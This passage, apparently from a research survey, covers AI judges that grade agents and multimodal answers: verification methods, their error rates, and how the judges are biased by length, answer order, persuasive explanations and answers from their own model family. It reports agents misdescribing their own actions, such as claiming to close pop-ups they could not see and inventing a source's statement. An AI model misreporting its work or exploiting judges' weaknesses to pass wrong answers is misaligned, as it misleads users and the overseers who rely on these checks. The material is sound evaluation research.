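Asking a judge several times and taking the majority answer is a common way to make it more reliable, but this reinforces whichever answer the judge already favours. It works when the judge is usually right and its mistakes are scattered. On failed VisualWebArena runs, a single verdict was right only 48% of the time, and the majority of five independent verdicts at that rate would be right about 46% of the time. On successful runs, a single verdict was right 91% of the time, and the majority of five would be right 99% of the time.

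Using repeated verdicts changed little. The share of failures detected went from 47% to 48% on VisualWebArena and from 63% to 62% on OSWorld. The share of successes recognized on VisualWebArena rose only from 90% to 92%, a much smaller gain than independent verdicts would have produced, so the repeated verdicts on a given run probably contained the same mistake.

Andrade and colleagues also tried an existing judge prompt with a rubric written for the benchmark. This raised detection of failures on VisualWebArena from 47% to 53%, but recognition of successes fell from 90% to 83%, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged at 66%. A likely reason is that a rubric written for many tasks can list the kinds of things to check, but the judge still has to work out what a particular task requires. It does this when it can already see the agent's work, so it can easily treat whatever the agent did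 as sufficient.

### Describing success before seeing the work

Andrade and colleagues' remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the judgment into two steps. The judge first receives the task and the opening screenshot and describes how a good attempt should go, without seeing what the agent did. It then evaluates the agent's trajectory against that description.

One task was to add the least expensive opaque phone case to a shopping cart. Before seeing the agent's work, a judge might write that the agent should search for opaque cases, sort them by price, confirm that the cheapest one is opaque and add it to the cart. An agent that added the first search result would have skipped several of those steps. Without the description, the judge could more easily accept the work because the agent had found a phone case and put it in the cart.

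| Judge | False pass rate, one step | False pass rate, two steps | Missed success rate, one step | Missed success rate, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% | 49% | 4% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 35% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 13% | 14% | 15% |

GPT-4.1 Mini gained the most, with its false pass rate falling by 25 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 21 more of every 100 failures but also rejected 6 more of every 100 successes. GPT-5 had less room to improve, but it rejected almost no additional successes with the method.

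Some of those extra rejections may be defensible. When an agent was told to buy the cheapest product and bought the first search result, the scripts passed it if that result happened to be the cheapest. The two-step judge rejected such runs because the agent had never checked the price. Whether this is an error depends on whether the user cares only about this purchase or also wants the agent to get the next one right.

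The harm from rejecting good work also depends on timing, because an agent can recover from a wrong rejection only while it is still working. In another experiment, a judge watched an agent on VisualWebArena and could send it feedback during the task. The agent succeeded on 45% of tasks without a judge, 46% with an ordinary judge and 54% with the two-step judge. The two-step judge wrongly objected on 7.4% of tasks, but the agent usually recovered, and only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure.

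### Microsoft's Universal Verifier

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues published in April 2026, also sets the criteria for success before examining the agent's work, but divides the judgment into many more steps. Earlier judges were simpler. The judge from WebVoyager, a benchmark for web agents, receives the agent's final answer and all the screenshots, or the last 30 if there are too many. WebJudge extracts key points from the task, rates each screenshot for relevance and sends the most relevant ones to the judge with the full list of actions.

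The Universal Verifier first writes a rubric from the task alone. In one task, an agent had to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and then buy it on Amazon. The criteria included identifying the recommended face wash, finding it on Amazon, and going through the purchase up to the point where the agent would need permission to pay. The verifier then gives preliminary scores based on the text record of the agent's actions, without screenshots.

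Next, the verifier rates every screenshot's relevance to each criterion from 0 to 10. Of the 14 screenshots in this run, the tenth scored 10 for identifying the face wash and 0 for the purchase, while the last scored the reverse. The verifier then keeps only the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion. A magazine page from early in the run therefore stays available for judging the criterion it helps with, even though it is irrelevant to the purchase. WebJudge, which selects screenshots for the task as a whole, could discard that page in favour of several views of the shopping cart.

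The verifier then examines the selected screenshots and writes down the evidence in them. It also checks which conditional criteria apply and whether the rubric's assumptions hold, for example whether the product exists. It then scores the rubric again, trusting the screenshots over anything the agent claimed. In the face-wash run, the agent had copied the brand name Cardon as "Caron" and lost a point for it. In another run, an agent reported that a model improved image captioning by 6.2%, but the figure in the paper the agent had opened was 2.8%. Comparing the first and second scores helps expose claims like these.

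The verifier checks separately for side effects, which a rubric written in advance can't fully cover. One agent was asked to compare shipping options for a car part, but it also put the part in the shopping cart. The verifier flags this unrequested action even if the comparison is correct.

Finally, the verifier reports how well the agent worked (the process score), whether the user got what they asked for (the outcome verdict), and where any failures occurred. It can run the last scoring steps several times and take the median process score and the majority outcome. Even without this repetition, judging a typical trajectory with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls. Most of these can run at the same time, but the method still takes far more computation than a single call.

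### What makes a good rubric

Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of the improvement in kappa during the verifier's development. Rubrics often included criteria that the user had never asked for. For example, one task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by the performers on Spotify, but an early rubric also required ticket information and links to both sites. The agent's work failed with 5 out of 9 points under that rubric and passed with 5 out of 6 under the improved one.

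When the rubric was written and scored in a single step, the model also tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met, which is another form of agreement bias. Rosset and colleagues fixed this by writing the rubric before the model sees the trajectory, as the two-step method does with its description of success.

The verifier also needed rules about which mistakes matter. Early versions failed agents for trivial faults, such as not distinguishing an apartment from a rental unit. An AI agent that helped tune the prompts added a test of whether a reasonable user would call the result useful. This corrected more than ten successes that had been marked as failures.

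The same AI agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, also tried to write all the verifier's prompts from scratch. It reached about 70% of the human expert's quality in 5% of the time, but mostly made small adjustments and missed the larger changes behind the expert's biggest gains. When it started from the expert's finished prompts, it improved them slightly. But some of its apparent progress was chance, because the same prompts produced kappas from 0.64 to 0.71.

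### How accurate the Universal Verifier is

Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench to measure the verifier. For the benchmark, Microsoft's own experts labelled a set of 140 trajectories, and outside raters hired through the company Browserbase labelled a set of 106. The table gives the results for the outcome verdict, with the Microsoft set first.

| Judge | Base model | Cohen's kappa | False pass rate | Missed success rate |
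|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |

The Universal Verifier rarely passed a failed run, but it rejected almost a third of the successful ones. On the Microsoft set, WebJudge with its usual model rejected about as many successful runs and passed far more failed ones, so the Universal Verifier was better. On the Browserbase set, WebJudge rejected only 12% of successful runs, so the choice between them depends on which error is worse.

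These figures are less certain than they look. The team used the Microsoft set to develop the verifier, so the 0.64 wasn't measured on fresh data. The error rates for the Browserbase set imply that only about 18 of its 106 runs succeeded, so the 31% is based on five or six missed successes. The kappa of 0.58 comes from labels that raters could revise after seeing the verifier's verdict. Against their original labels, it was 0.39. Two raters agreed with each other at 0.57 before seeing the verdict, so the claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other doesn't hold for their independent judgments.

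All the labelled runs also came from one small agent, Fara-7B, and the error rates don't seem to apply to stronger agents. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the Universal Verifier passed 71% of GPT-5's runs. If it had missed 31% of GPT-5's successes, as it did with Fara-7B's, even a perfect agent would have scored only 69%. It must have missed a smaller share, perhaps because a stronger agent leaves clearer evidence that it has finished.

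### What a stronger base model changes

Rosset and colleagues also gave WebJudge and WebVoyager the same base model as their own verifier, without changing the prompts or the choice of screenshots. On the Microsoft set, this mostly replaced false passes with missed successes. WebVoyager's false pass rate fell from 45% to 10%, but its missed success rate rose from 24% to 44%. WebJudge became stricter, rejecting 57% of the successes, and its kappa fell.

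GPT-5.2 appears to require more evidence before it passes a run. That catches unsupported claims, but a cautious model will also reject a successful run if the procedure omits the screenshot that confirms the success, or if the model overlooks that screenshot among 30 others.

The tradeoff was less even on the Browserbase set, where the stronger model was a real improvement. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's false pass rate fell by 32 points, while its missed success rate rose by only 6.

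Holding the base model fixed gives a cleaner test of the procedure. With o4-mini, the Universal Verifier had a false pass rate of 15% and a missed success rate of 25% on the Microsoft set, both lower than WebJudge's with the same model. With GPT-4o, it also made fewer errors of both kinds than WebVoyager. But its false pass rate with GPT-4o was 36%, compared with 0% with GPT-5.2 in the same experiment. Rosset and colleagues attribute the verifier's advantage to its design. The comparison supports this for overall accuracy, but the verifier also needed a strict model to nearly eliminate false passes.

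### Extracted evidence and raw images

The Universal Verifier turns screenshots into written evidence before it gives a verdict. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests that step separately. Its benchmark has 220 tasks on English and Korean websites and checks whether an agent's answer is based on something it saw. In one task, an agent had to report what the health site WebMD says about burnout. It gave a confident and plausible summary, but it had only reached a page of search results with titles such as "Diabetes Burnout". The statement it attributed to WebMD never appeared on screen.

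One judge first lists the visible text and relevant visual details in the screenshots. It then matches this evidence with the claims in the agent's answer and with a human-written list of facts the agent needed to check, before deciding whether the evidence supports the answer. Its verdicts matched human labels on 91% of 126 trajectories, with a kappa of 0.86.

The researchers then changed only the input, keeping the judge model and the trajectories the same. The table shows how often the judge agreed with people.

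| Input to the judge | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted evidence | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| Reduced version of the full trajectory | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Groups of eight images with previously extracted text | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Groups of eight images | 63% | 58% | 58% |

Agreement was 17 to 39 points higher with extracted evidence, and long trajectories were no harder to judge than short ones. Extracting evidence lets the model read the images without also having to keep track of the task's requirements and reach a verdict.

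The method can only use what the first step records. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the extracted list left out its details, so the later steps couldn't confirm the answer. This probably happens most with charts, maps and photographs, because much of what they show is hard to put into words before anyone knows which details will matter. The human-written lists also take work, although people seem to agree on what belongs in them. Two annotators independently wrote equivalent lists for 48 of 50 tasks.

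Requiring evidence makes agents look much less reliable. Google's Gemini agent appeared to complete 83% of the tasks, but only 49% of its runs also included the necessary checks and an answer based entirely on what the agent had seen. This standard is stricter than correctness, because an agent fails if it gives the right answer from memory. Requiring evidence makes sense for a price or an opening time, which may have changed since the model's training, but a user who needs a stable fact may not care where it came from.

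### A small study with animations

Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *BrowserArena*, also found that pictures could make a judge less accurate. Each user submitted a web task, watched two agents attempt it and voted for the better agent. On 25 of these tasks, GPT-4o agreed with the original user 79% of the time when it read only the text record of each run. Agreement fell to 68% when it also saw animations of the screen, and to 48% when it saw only the animations.

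The drop from 79% to 68% on 25 tasks is about three verdicts, so it could easily be chance. When a new group of people rated these comparisons, their majority vote matched the original user's choice on only 63% of tasks, mostly because people differed on when to call a tie.

The text record isn't a safe substitute for images either, because it contains the agent's own description of its goals and actions, which can be false. DeepSeek-R1, the only agent in the study that couldn't see images, repeatedly told users that it had closed pop-up banners it had no way of seeing. Users still ranked it first of the five agents. A judge that reads only the text may agree with users partly because both accepted the agent's claims.

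### Work that has to be tried out

A recording shows only what the agent looked at. If an agent builds a website, its screenshots may show a neat page but not whether the buttons work, so the judge has to try the buttons or read the code to work out what they do.

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) collected 654 pairs of websites that models had built for the same request. GPT-4.1, the best judge, received the code and an opening screenshot of each site and chose the same winner as the experts 70.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for human raters. GPT-4.1 matched the experts 69.6% of the time when it received only the code and 60.6% when it received only the screenshot, so it relied mostly on the code.

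Li and colleagues also built a judge that uses the websites. One model plans the tests, an agent called UI-TARS-1.5 carries them out by clicking and typing, and another model turns the results into a verdict. When each judged one site at a time, this system matched the experts' preferences 60.6% of the time, and GPT-4.1, working from the code and screenshot, matched them 60.9% of the time.

A second test, with 502 checks of whether a function worked, helps to explain why. Both judges were right 75.1% of the time but made different mistakes. GPT-4.1, which read the code, identified 90.0% of the working functions and was right 72.1% of the time when it marked a function as working. The interactive judge identified only 70.3% of the working functions but was right 82.4% of the time when it marked one as working. Reading the code can reveal a button and its intended effect without showing that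 the effect happens. An agent that tries the button gets better evidence, but if it can't navigate the site, it reports its own failure as a fault in the website.

Combining the two methods raised GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts from 65.0% to only 66.2%. A more capable agent would probably help more, since UI-TARS-1.5 dates from 2025 and its own trouble with the sites caused many of the missed functions.

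Li and colleagues also used rubrics that broke each request into small yes-or-no tests, grouped under what the user intended, how the page looks and how it behaves. Two experts chose the same result for 65% of pairs without these rubrics and about 90% with them. Most of the improvement came from agreeing on when two sites were tied, because the experts already agreed 91% of the time when ties were left out.

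The rubrics helped models grade one site at a time but made little difference when models compared two. Models also applied the rubrics' tests too literally. One rubric required a row of stars for rating a category called "Demonstration". The website had the same row labeled "Presentation". A person accepted this as equivalent, but both kinds of judge rejected it.

### Judges that inspect the live machine

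For tasks on a computer or phone, a judge can also check the state of the device after the agent finishes. *VeriCUA*, a Google system from October 2026, looks at the interface and reads files, databases and settings. For example, a screenshot may show the right text in a note that the agent never saved, and the judge can catch this by checking the stored file.

The system explores the available apps and folders before writing its rubric, whereas the Universal Verifier writes its rubric from the task alone. Exploring first helps the judge learn where an unfamiliar app keeps its notes, but it could also let the agent's choices shape the criteria. *VeriCUA* limits that risk by requiring every essential criterion to come from the user's instruction. The judge uses what it finds on the machine only to interpret those criteria and decide where to look.

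The judge then chooses one check at a time, based on what the previous checks left open. It can use the agent's claim to have finished to decide where to look, but not to count a criterion as met. The judge counts a criterion as met when a reliable source, such as a saved file, confirms it, and as unmet only when two separate checks contradict it. Otherwise the criterion stays open, and the judge may decline to give a verdict.

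In the table below, a refusal to decide counts as a fail. The plain judge uses the same base model, Gemini 3 Flash, but gives a verdict from the recorded observations in a single step.

| Environment | False pass rate, plain judge | False pass rate, *VeriCUA* | Missed success rate, plain judge | Missed success rate, *VeriCUA* | *VeriCUA* gave no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 30.3% | 12.1% | 18% |
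| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 25.0% | 28.7% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 30% |

Inspecting the machine at least halved the false pass rate in every environment, and on phone tasks it also greatly reduced missed successes. Part of the drop in false passes comes from *VeriCUA*'s option to decline to give a verdict, which the plain judge didn't have. When *VeriCUA* gave a verdict, it was right 89% to 95% of the time.

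Access to the machine doesn't by itself make a judge reliable. A simpler method had a model write one checking program for each task and run it once. Its false pass rate on the scientific software was 21.7%, about four times that of *VeriCUA*, because the model wrote the programs without first exploring the software, so they could check the wrong place for information.

The reference labels may favour *VeriCUA* because they come from the benchmarks' own scripts, which, like the judge, read the state of the machine. On AndroidWorld, the judge could read every data store that the scripts could. Agreement with the scripts shows that the judge found the same evidence, but not that a user would have been satisfied.

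Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, checked a similar judge's verdicts against people's. To save time, their judge starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If it can't decide from these, it opens earlier screenshots, and it operates the machine only if those aren't enough either. To buy a particular book, the agent has to find the shop, search, order and pay, but the judge may only need to open the list of orders.

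Before judging, the system removes the agent's plans and self-assessment from the summary and keeps what appeared on screen and what the agent did. A result from another screenshot-based judge supports this choice. Its accuracy on a weak agent's runs fell slightly, from 86.7% to 85.3%, when it also received the agent's full text.

On OSWorld tasks, the verdicts of Cui and colleagues' judge matched human judgments on 92.9% of a strong agent's runs and 93.4% of a weak agent's. They matched the benchmark's scripts on only 83.1% and 85.0%. Most of the difference came from successful runs that the scripts had wrongly marked as failures, so studies that rely on unrevised scripts can count a judge's correct passes as false positives.

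A judge that operates a machine can also change it. If it accidentally saves a document, for example, it may create the evidence it was looking for. *VeriCUA* therefore restricts the judge to read-only commands and checks afterwards that the relevant files haven't changed. On AndroidWorld, it also works from a saved copy of the phone's final state, so that a second check starts from the same point.

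Often the machine is no longer available to inspect, and the judge has only a recording. When *VeriCUA* judged web tasks from recordings alone, it couldn't decide 23% of them from the evidence and used a quick initial judgment instead. On Sun and colleagues' difficult subset, which also consists of recordings, its accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 65.7% for the best other method the team tested with the same base model.

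## Testing a judge for systematic bias

A judge can agree with people for the wrong reason. If the longer of two answers is usually better, a judge that always picks the longer one will look accurate until it is tested on items where length and quality are unrelated. Researchers look for such biases by changing one thing about an item, running the judge again and comparing the two verdicts.

### A test procedure

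The tester starts with items that people have labelled, including plenty of bad ones, and runs the judge on them twice without changing anything. The differences between the two runs show how much the verdicts vary by chance. The tester then makes one of the changes below, keeps the prompt and settings the same, and runs the judge again. The change matters only if the verdicts differ more than they did between the two unchanged runs.

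| Change | What a sound judge does |
|---|---|
| Swap the order of two answers | Picks the same answer |
| Pad an answer with filler | Does not prefer it for its length |
| Black out the image | Lowers the score or declines to judge |
| Replace the image with an unrelated one | Lowers the score or declines to judge |
| Remove the question | Lowers the score if the answer makes no sense without it |
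| Add an explanation to a wrong answer | Still rejects the answer |
| Use answers from the judge's own model family | Makes errors as often as on other models' answers |

Testing whether a judge favors its own model family needs a different design, because the tester can't change which model wrote an answer while keeping the answer the same. The tester has to collect answers from the judge's family and another family, label each one right or wrong independently of the judge, and check whether the judge passes more of the wrong answers from its own family.

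Good and bad items also need separate results, because a change that makes the judge more lenient raises the pass rate for both.

### Missing and swapped evidence

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 multimodal models with nine such changes in April 2026. Its 1,804 items use images from 29 existing benchmarks and include charts, documents, photographs and mathematics problems. In the main test, the judge scored one response to one question from 1 to 10, before and after the change.

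Five of the changes remove or replace something the judge needs, so the score should fall. The measure for these is bias-deviation (BD). If y is the original score and ŷ the score after the change, then

BD = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1), for items where y is above 1.

If a score falls from 9 to 8, the deviation is (9 − 8) / (9 − 1) = 0.125, where the denominator is the largest possible drop from 9. A fall from 9 to 1 gives a deviation of 1, and a rise counts as 0. A higher deviation is better.

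The other four changes shouldn't matter, such as adding an irrelevant image to a question that needs none. For these, bias-conformity (BC) measures how stable the score is:

BC = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y).

The same drop from 9 to 8 gives a conformity of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. A judge that lowers its score by one point therefore does poorly when an image is missing but fairly well when the change is harmless.

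The table shows the bias-deviation of three leading judges from late 2025.

| Judge | Image blacked out | Question removed | Both removed | Image swapped | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

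For a response that first scored 9, GPT-5.1's result on blacked-out images corresponds to a drop of about 1.5 points, compared with 5.4 for Claude and 7.3 for Gemini. The task in one item was to add up numbers along a spiral drawn in the image. GPT-5.1 gave the response 10 out of 10 both with the image and with a black rectangle in its place. In the second case, it wrote that the spiral in the image confirmed the numbers.

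Judges nearly always detected when the question didn't match the response, but they were much worse at detecting when the image didn't. Sometimes a judge identified the mismatch but disregarded it. In one case, Lee and colleagues took a response that used figures from a financial report and replaced the report with a picture of elephants. Qwen3-VL-30B recognized the elephants but treated them as irrelevant to the task because the sums were right.

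When the question was removed, even Gemini 3 Pro scored only 0.28, and Claude scored highest, at 0.59. A low score on this test is less alarming than one on blacked-out images, because many responses reveal what the question was. For example, one response states that the tag on a black shirt with white text gives the size as medium. A judge can check that against the image without seeing the question, so a perfect judge wouldn't necessarily score 1.

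The conformity results look better, with averages from 0.84 to 0.91 for the four harmless changes. Some of the remaining differences in score are probably chance. GPT-5.1's scores for the same item had a variance of 0.6 between runs, so two runs could differ by as much as 1.1 points on average. Its conformity of 0.87 on altered images also corresponds to a shift of about 1.1 points for a response that first scored 9. In addition, some of the alterations mirror or rotate the image, which can make a true statement about left and right false.

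Letting the judge think before answering usually helped. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.54 on blacked-out images without thinking and 0.68 with it. Model size was a poor predictor of performance. A judge model with 72 billion parameters did slightly worse overall than the 7-billion version from the same series.

### Preferring the fuller answer

A judge that is unaffected by a black rectangle may not be using the real image either. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having judges choose between two answers to a question about an image, with and without the image. On pairs from the 2024 *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six judges and two benchmarks, the largest gain from including the image was 4 points, and two judges did slightly better without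 it on one benchmark.

The judges seemed to choose the more informative answer, meaning the one that added more facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. In one case, a judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One answer was that the image didn't show the name, and the other gave a name supposedly written on a bench. The judge preferred the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the name couldn't be determined.

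To measure the habit, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image. They then defined

informativeness bias = accuracy when people preferred the fuller answer − accuracy when people preferred the other one.

GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of pairs where people preferred the fuller answer and 26.3% of the rest. The difference of 59 percentage points is its bias toward fuller answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the bias was 41 points.

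This weakness was hard to see on the benchmark because people preferred the fuller answer in 68% of its pairs. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was therefore about 0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 = 66.4%. If the pairs had been evenly split, it would have been about 56%. Always choosing the fuller answer would have scored 68% on the original mix, slightly better than GPT-4o, without using the image.

The test may overstate GPT-4o's bias, since GPT-4o's preferences in text also determined which answer counted as fuller. But that can't explain the similar results for Llama 3.2 (53 points) and LLaVA-1.6 (60 points). All three are older models, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on judges from 2026.

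### Length

More informative answers tend to be longer, but length explains only part of the informativeness bias. When Zou and colleagues used only pairs of answers of nearly equal length, GPT-4o's bias fell from 59 to 45 points.

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of length more directly with M-JudgeBench, a set of 3,712 answer pairs. Each pair contains a better and a worse answer to a question about an image. The table shows how often the judge picked the better answer when the two differed greatly in length.

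| Judge | Short correct reasoning, long wrong reasoning | Long correct reasoning, short wrong reasoning | Correct answer without reasoning, wrong answer with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 74% | 23% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 47% | 72% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 79% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77% | 40% | 4% |

GPT-4.1 strongly favoured longer reasoning, while Qwen3-VL-4B favoured shorter reasoning. Subtracting points for length might therefore reduce GPT-4.1's bias but worsen Qwen3-VL-4B's.

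The very low figures for answers without reasoning exaggerate judges' bias toward longer answers. This test used questions that all of the benchmark's answering models had failed to solve. A judge that can't solve them either way has some reason to trust an answer that shows its work over a bare "Final Answer: B". The result shows that a judge can prefer wrong reasoning to a correct answer without reasoning, but not that length was the cause.

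A cleaner test keeps the content fixed. Lee and colleagues took 200 items, padded a copy of each response with redundant sentences, and showed judges both versions in both orders. Judges differed widely, but padding influenced them more than order did, and some strongly preferred the padded version.

### Explanations that make wrong answers believable

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 14 judges on answers to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models invent details. It kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation. The main set contained 96 wrong and 84 correct answers, all from GPT-5.4 mini.

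The study measures the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects (the correct rejection rate, or CRR) and the share of correct answers that it rejects (the incorrect rejection rate, or IRR). The false pass rate is 100% minus the CRR, and the IRR is the equivalent of the missed success rate for agents. The table shows averages for all 14 judges.

| Text added to the answer | Correct rejection rate | Incorrect rejection rate |
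|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| The reasoning that produced the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic text about examining the image | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Explanation of a different item | 74.5% | 54.0% |

An ordinary explanation misled the judges as much as arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery and threats. The explanation had to support the particular answer, since generic text had almost no effect. Even after calling an answer "definitely incorrect", judges accepted it 36–39% of the time when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% for generic text.

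Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, a method for separating how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. It uses

d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR) and c = ½ [z(CRR) + z(IRR)],

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. Using the averages in the table, a plain justification changes d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges were about as good as before at telling answers apart, but they had become more willing to accept both kinds.

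Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because accepting more correct answers nearly offset accepting more wrong ones. Reporting only accuracy would have hidden most of the problem.

Harder questions don't fully explain why judges accept more wrong answers when those answers come with persuasive explanations. On a separate set of easy questions, 93% of which the judges could answer correctly themselves, they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers without persuasive explanations and about 77% with them. In another test, with 12 judges, a plain explanation lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 73% to 58%. Drawing a red box around the wrong object lowered it further, to 50%, even though the box only showed where the object was.

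Cai and colleagues ran the commercial models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so these judges may do better with more reasoning. But asking six open models to reason before giving a verdict didn't remove the effect. The effect was larger when the answer and explanation formed a single response, as they usually do in a conversation.

In the study's multi-turn condition, five judges saw three earlier exchanges between a user and an assistant before judging 100 of the items. A plain explanation lowered the average correct rejection rate by 12.8 points, the same as without the earlier exchanges. But these were unrelated text exchanges from another dataset, so the judges didn't have to remember anything or connect one turn with another. The result shows that some irrelevant text beforehand doesn't weaken the effect, but not how explanations influence a judge when the evidence is spread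 over several turns.

Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't follow the pattern. With the earlier exchanges included, it rejected 57% of the wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 66% when they came with one. The difference is only four answers out of 47, but its rejection rate also rose on the main set when answers came with a plain justification. GPT-5.6 Luna was the other exception on the main set, although explanations slightly misled it on a different set of images.

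### Answer order and generous scores

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. Lee and colleagues swapped the two answers in 200 pairs and found that some judges were much more consistent than others. The problem can be large, as it was for Qwen 3.5, which gave inconsistent verdicts in Huang and colleagues' test of image edits.

Accuracy alone can't reveal position bias. If the better answer comes first in half the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer will be right half the time, and so will a judge that guesses at random. Showing each pair again with the answers swapped distinguishes the two, because the first judge will choose a different answer on every pair and the second on about half.

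In *InterMT*, models did little better than chance at picking the conversation or turn that people preferred. Either position bias or guessing could produce that result. A test for position bias has to swap the order of whole conversations and keep the turns within each in their original order, since later turns depend on earlier ones.

Model judges can also score too generously. In the Image Reconstruction Game, all three model judges scored the final drawings higher than people did. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appear to have given nearly every *InterMT* conversation the same style score, which may have been the maximum.

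A judge is especially likely to be too generous when it scores a whole conversation. *InterMT* (Chen et al.) notes that the separate turns can score well even when the assistant has left out important steps. A judge that combines its impressions of those turns will score the conversation too highly.

To test whether a judge scores too high, a researcher can compare its average score with the average human score, separately for good and poor records. If the judge scores one point higher on both, subtracting a point fixes the problem. If it scores higher only on the poor records, it is probably missing faults, and applying the same correction to every score will not help.

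### Do judges favour their own family?

The evidence on self-preference is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that judges tended to score their own responses higher than other models'. But the study compared average scores without human ratings of the same responses, so some of the gap could be due to real differences in quality.

The Image Reconstruction Game found little favouritism in the average scores but a possible sign of it in GPT-5.2's choices between drawings, so it did not settle the question.

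Cai and colleagues used wrong answers from GPT-5.4 mini in the main test and a smaller set from Gemini 3 Flash in a follow-up. The table compares how many from each model the judges rejected when no explanation was attached.

| Judge | Rejected wrong answers from GPT-5.4 mini | Rejected wrong answers from Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 31% |
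| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 42% |
| Two Qwen3-VL models (average) | 42% | 39% |
| Two Gemma 3 models (average) | 51% | 59% |

All four GPT and Gemini judges were more lenient towards wrong answers from their own family. The Gemma models, which also come from Google, were not more lenient towards Gemini's. With only 96 wrong answers in the first set and 50 in the second, most of the individual differences could be due to chance, but it is hard to dismiss as chance that all four judges favoured their own family.

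Shared weaknesses could also cause this bias, even without favouritism. If a model misreads a chart when answering a question, it may misread the chart in the same way when judging the answer, and related models could do the same. Either cause matters when choosing a judge, because the judge passes mistakes that a model from another family might catch.

Changing which model wrote the explanation had a less consistent effect. In the main test, Gemini judges' rejection rate for wrong answers was about 6 points lower when Gemini 3 Flash had written the plain explanation than when GPT-5.4 mini had. For GPT judges, the difference was less than one point.

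### What the remedies achieved

Lee and colleagues let judges decline to give a score. GPT-5 mini declined 87% of the time when both the image and the question were missing, but only 9% when just the image was blacked out. The scores it still gave in the second case were almost as unresponsive as before. The option helps with items that are obviously impossible to judge, but not with responses that seem complete without the image.

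A more detailed prompt told the judge to set out criteria, inspect the question, image and response separately, and then combine its findings. This raised GPT-5 mini's bias-deviation from 0.11 to 0.37 on blacked-out images and from 0.18 to 0.40 on swapped images. But the judge became less stable under harmless changes and less responsive to a swapped question, where its score fell from nearly 1 to 0.85.

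The judge can also answer the question first and use its own answer as a reference. In Zou and colleagues' study, this reduced GPT-4o's informativeness bias from 59 to 49 points, but overall accuracy fell slightly. The judge began rejecting correct details because its own answer didn't mention them.

Zou and colleagues' solution, BIRCH, has the judge correct both candidate answers against the image and merge them into one reference before choosing between them. The reference keeps the correct details from both. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, and the eight judges tested improved by 2.6 to 9.8 points across the two benchmarks. In a timing test, BIRCH took about twice as long as ordinary judging.

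The bias is still large. When the fuller answer was the wrong one, GPT-4o with BIRCH chose correctly only 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. The judge can copy a false claim into its reference, or build a good reference and still prefer the fuller answer.

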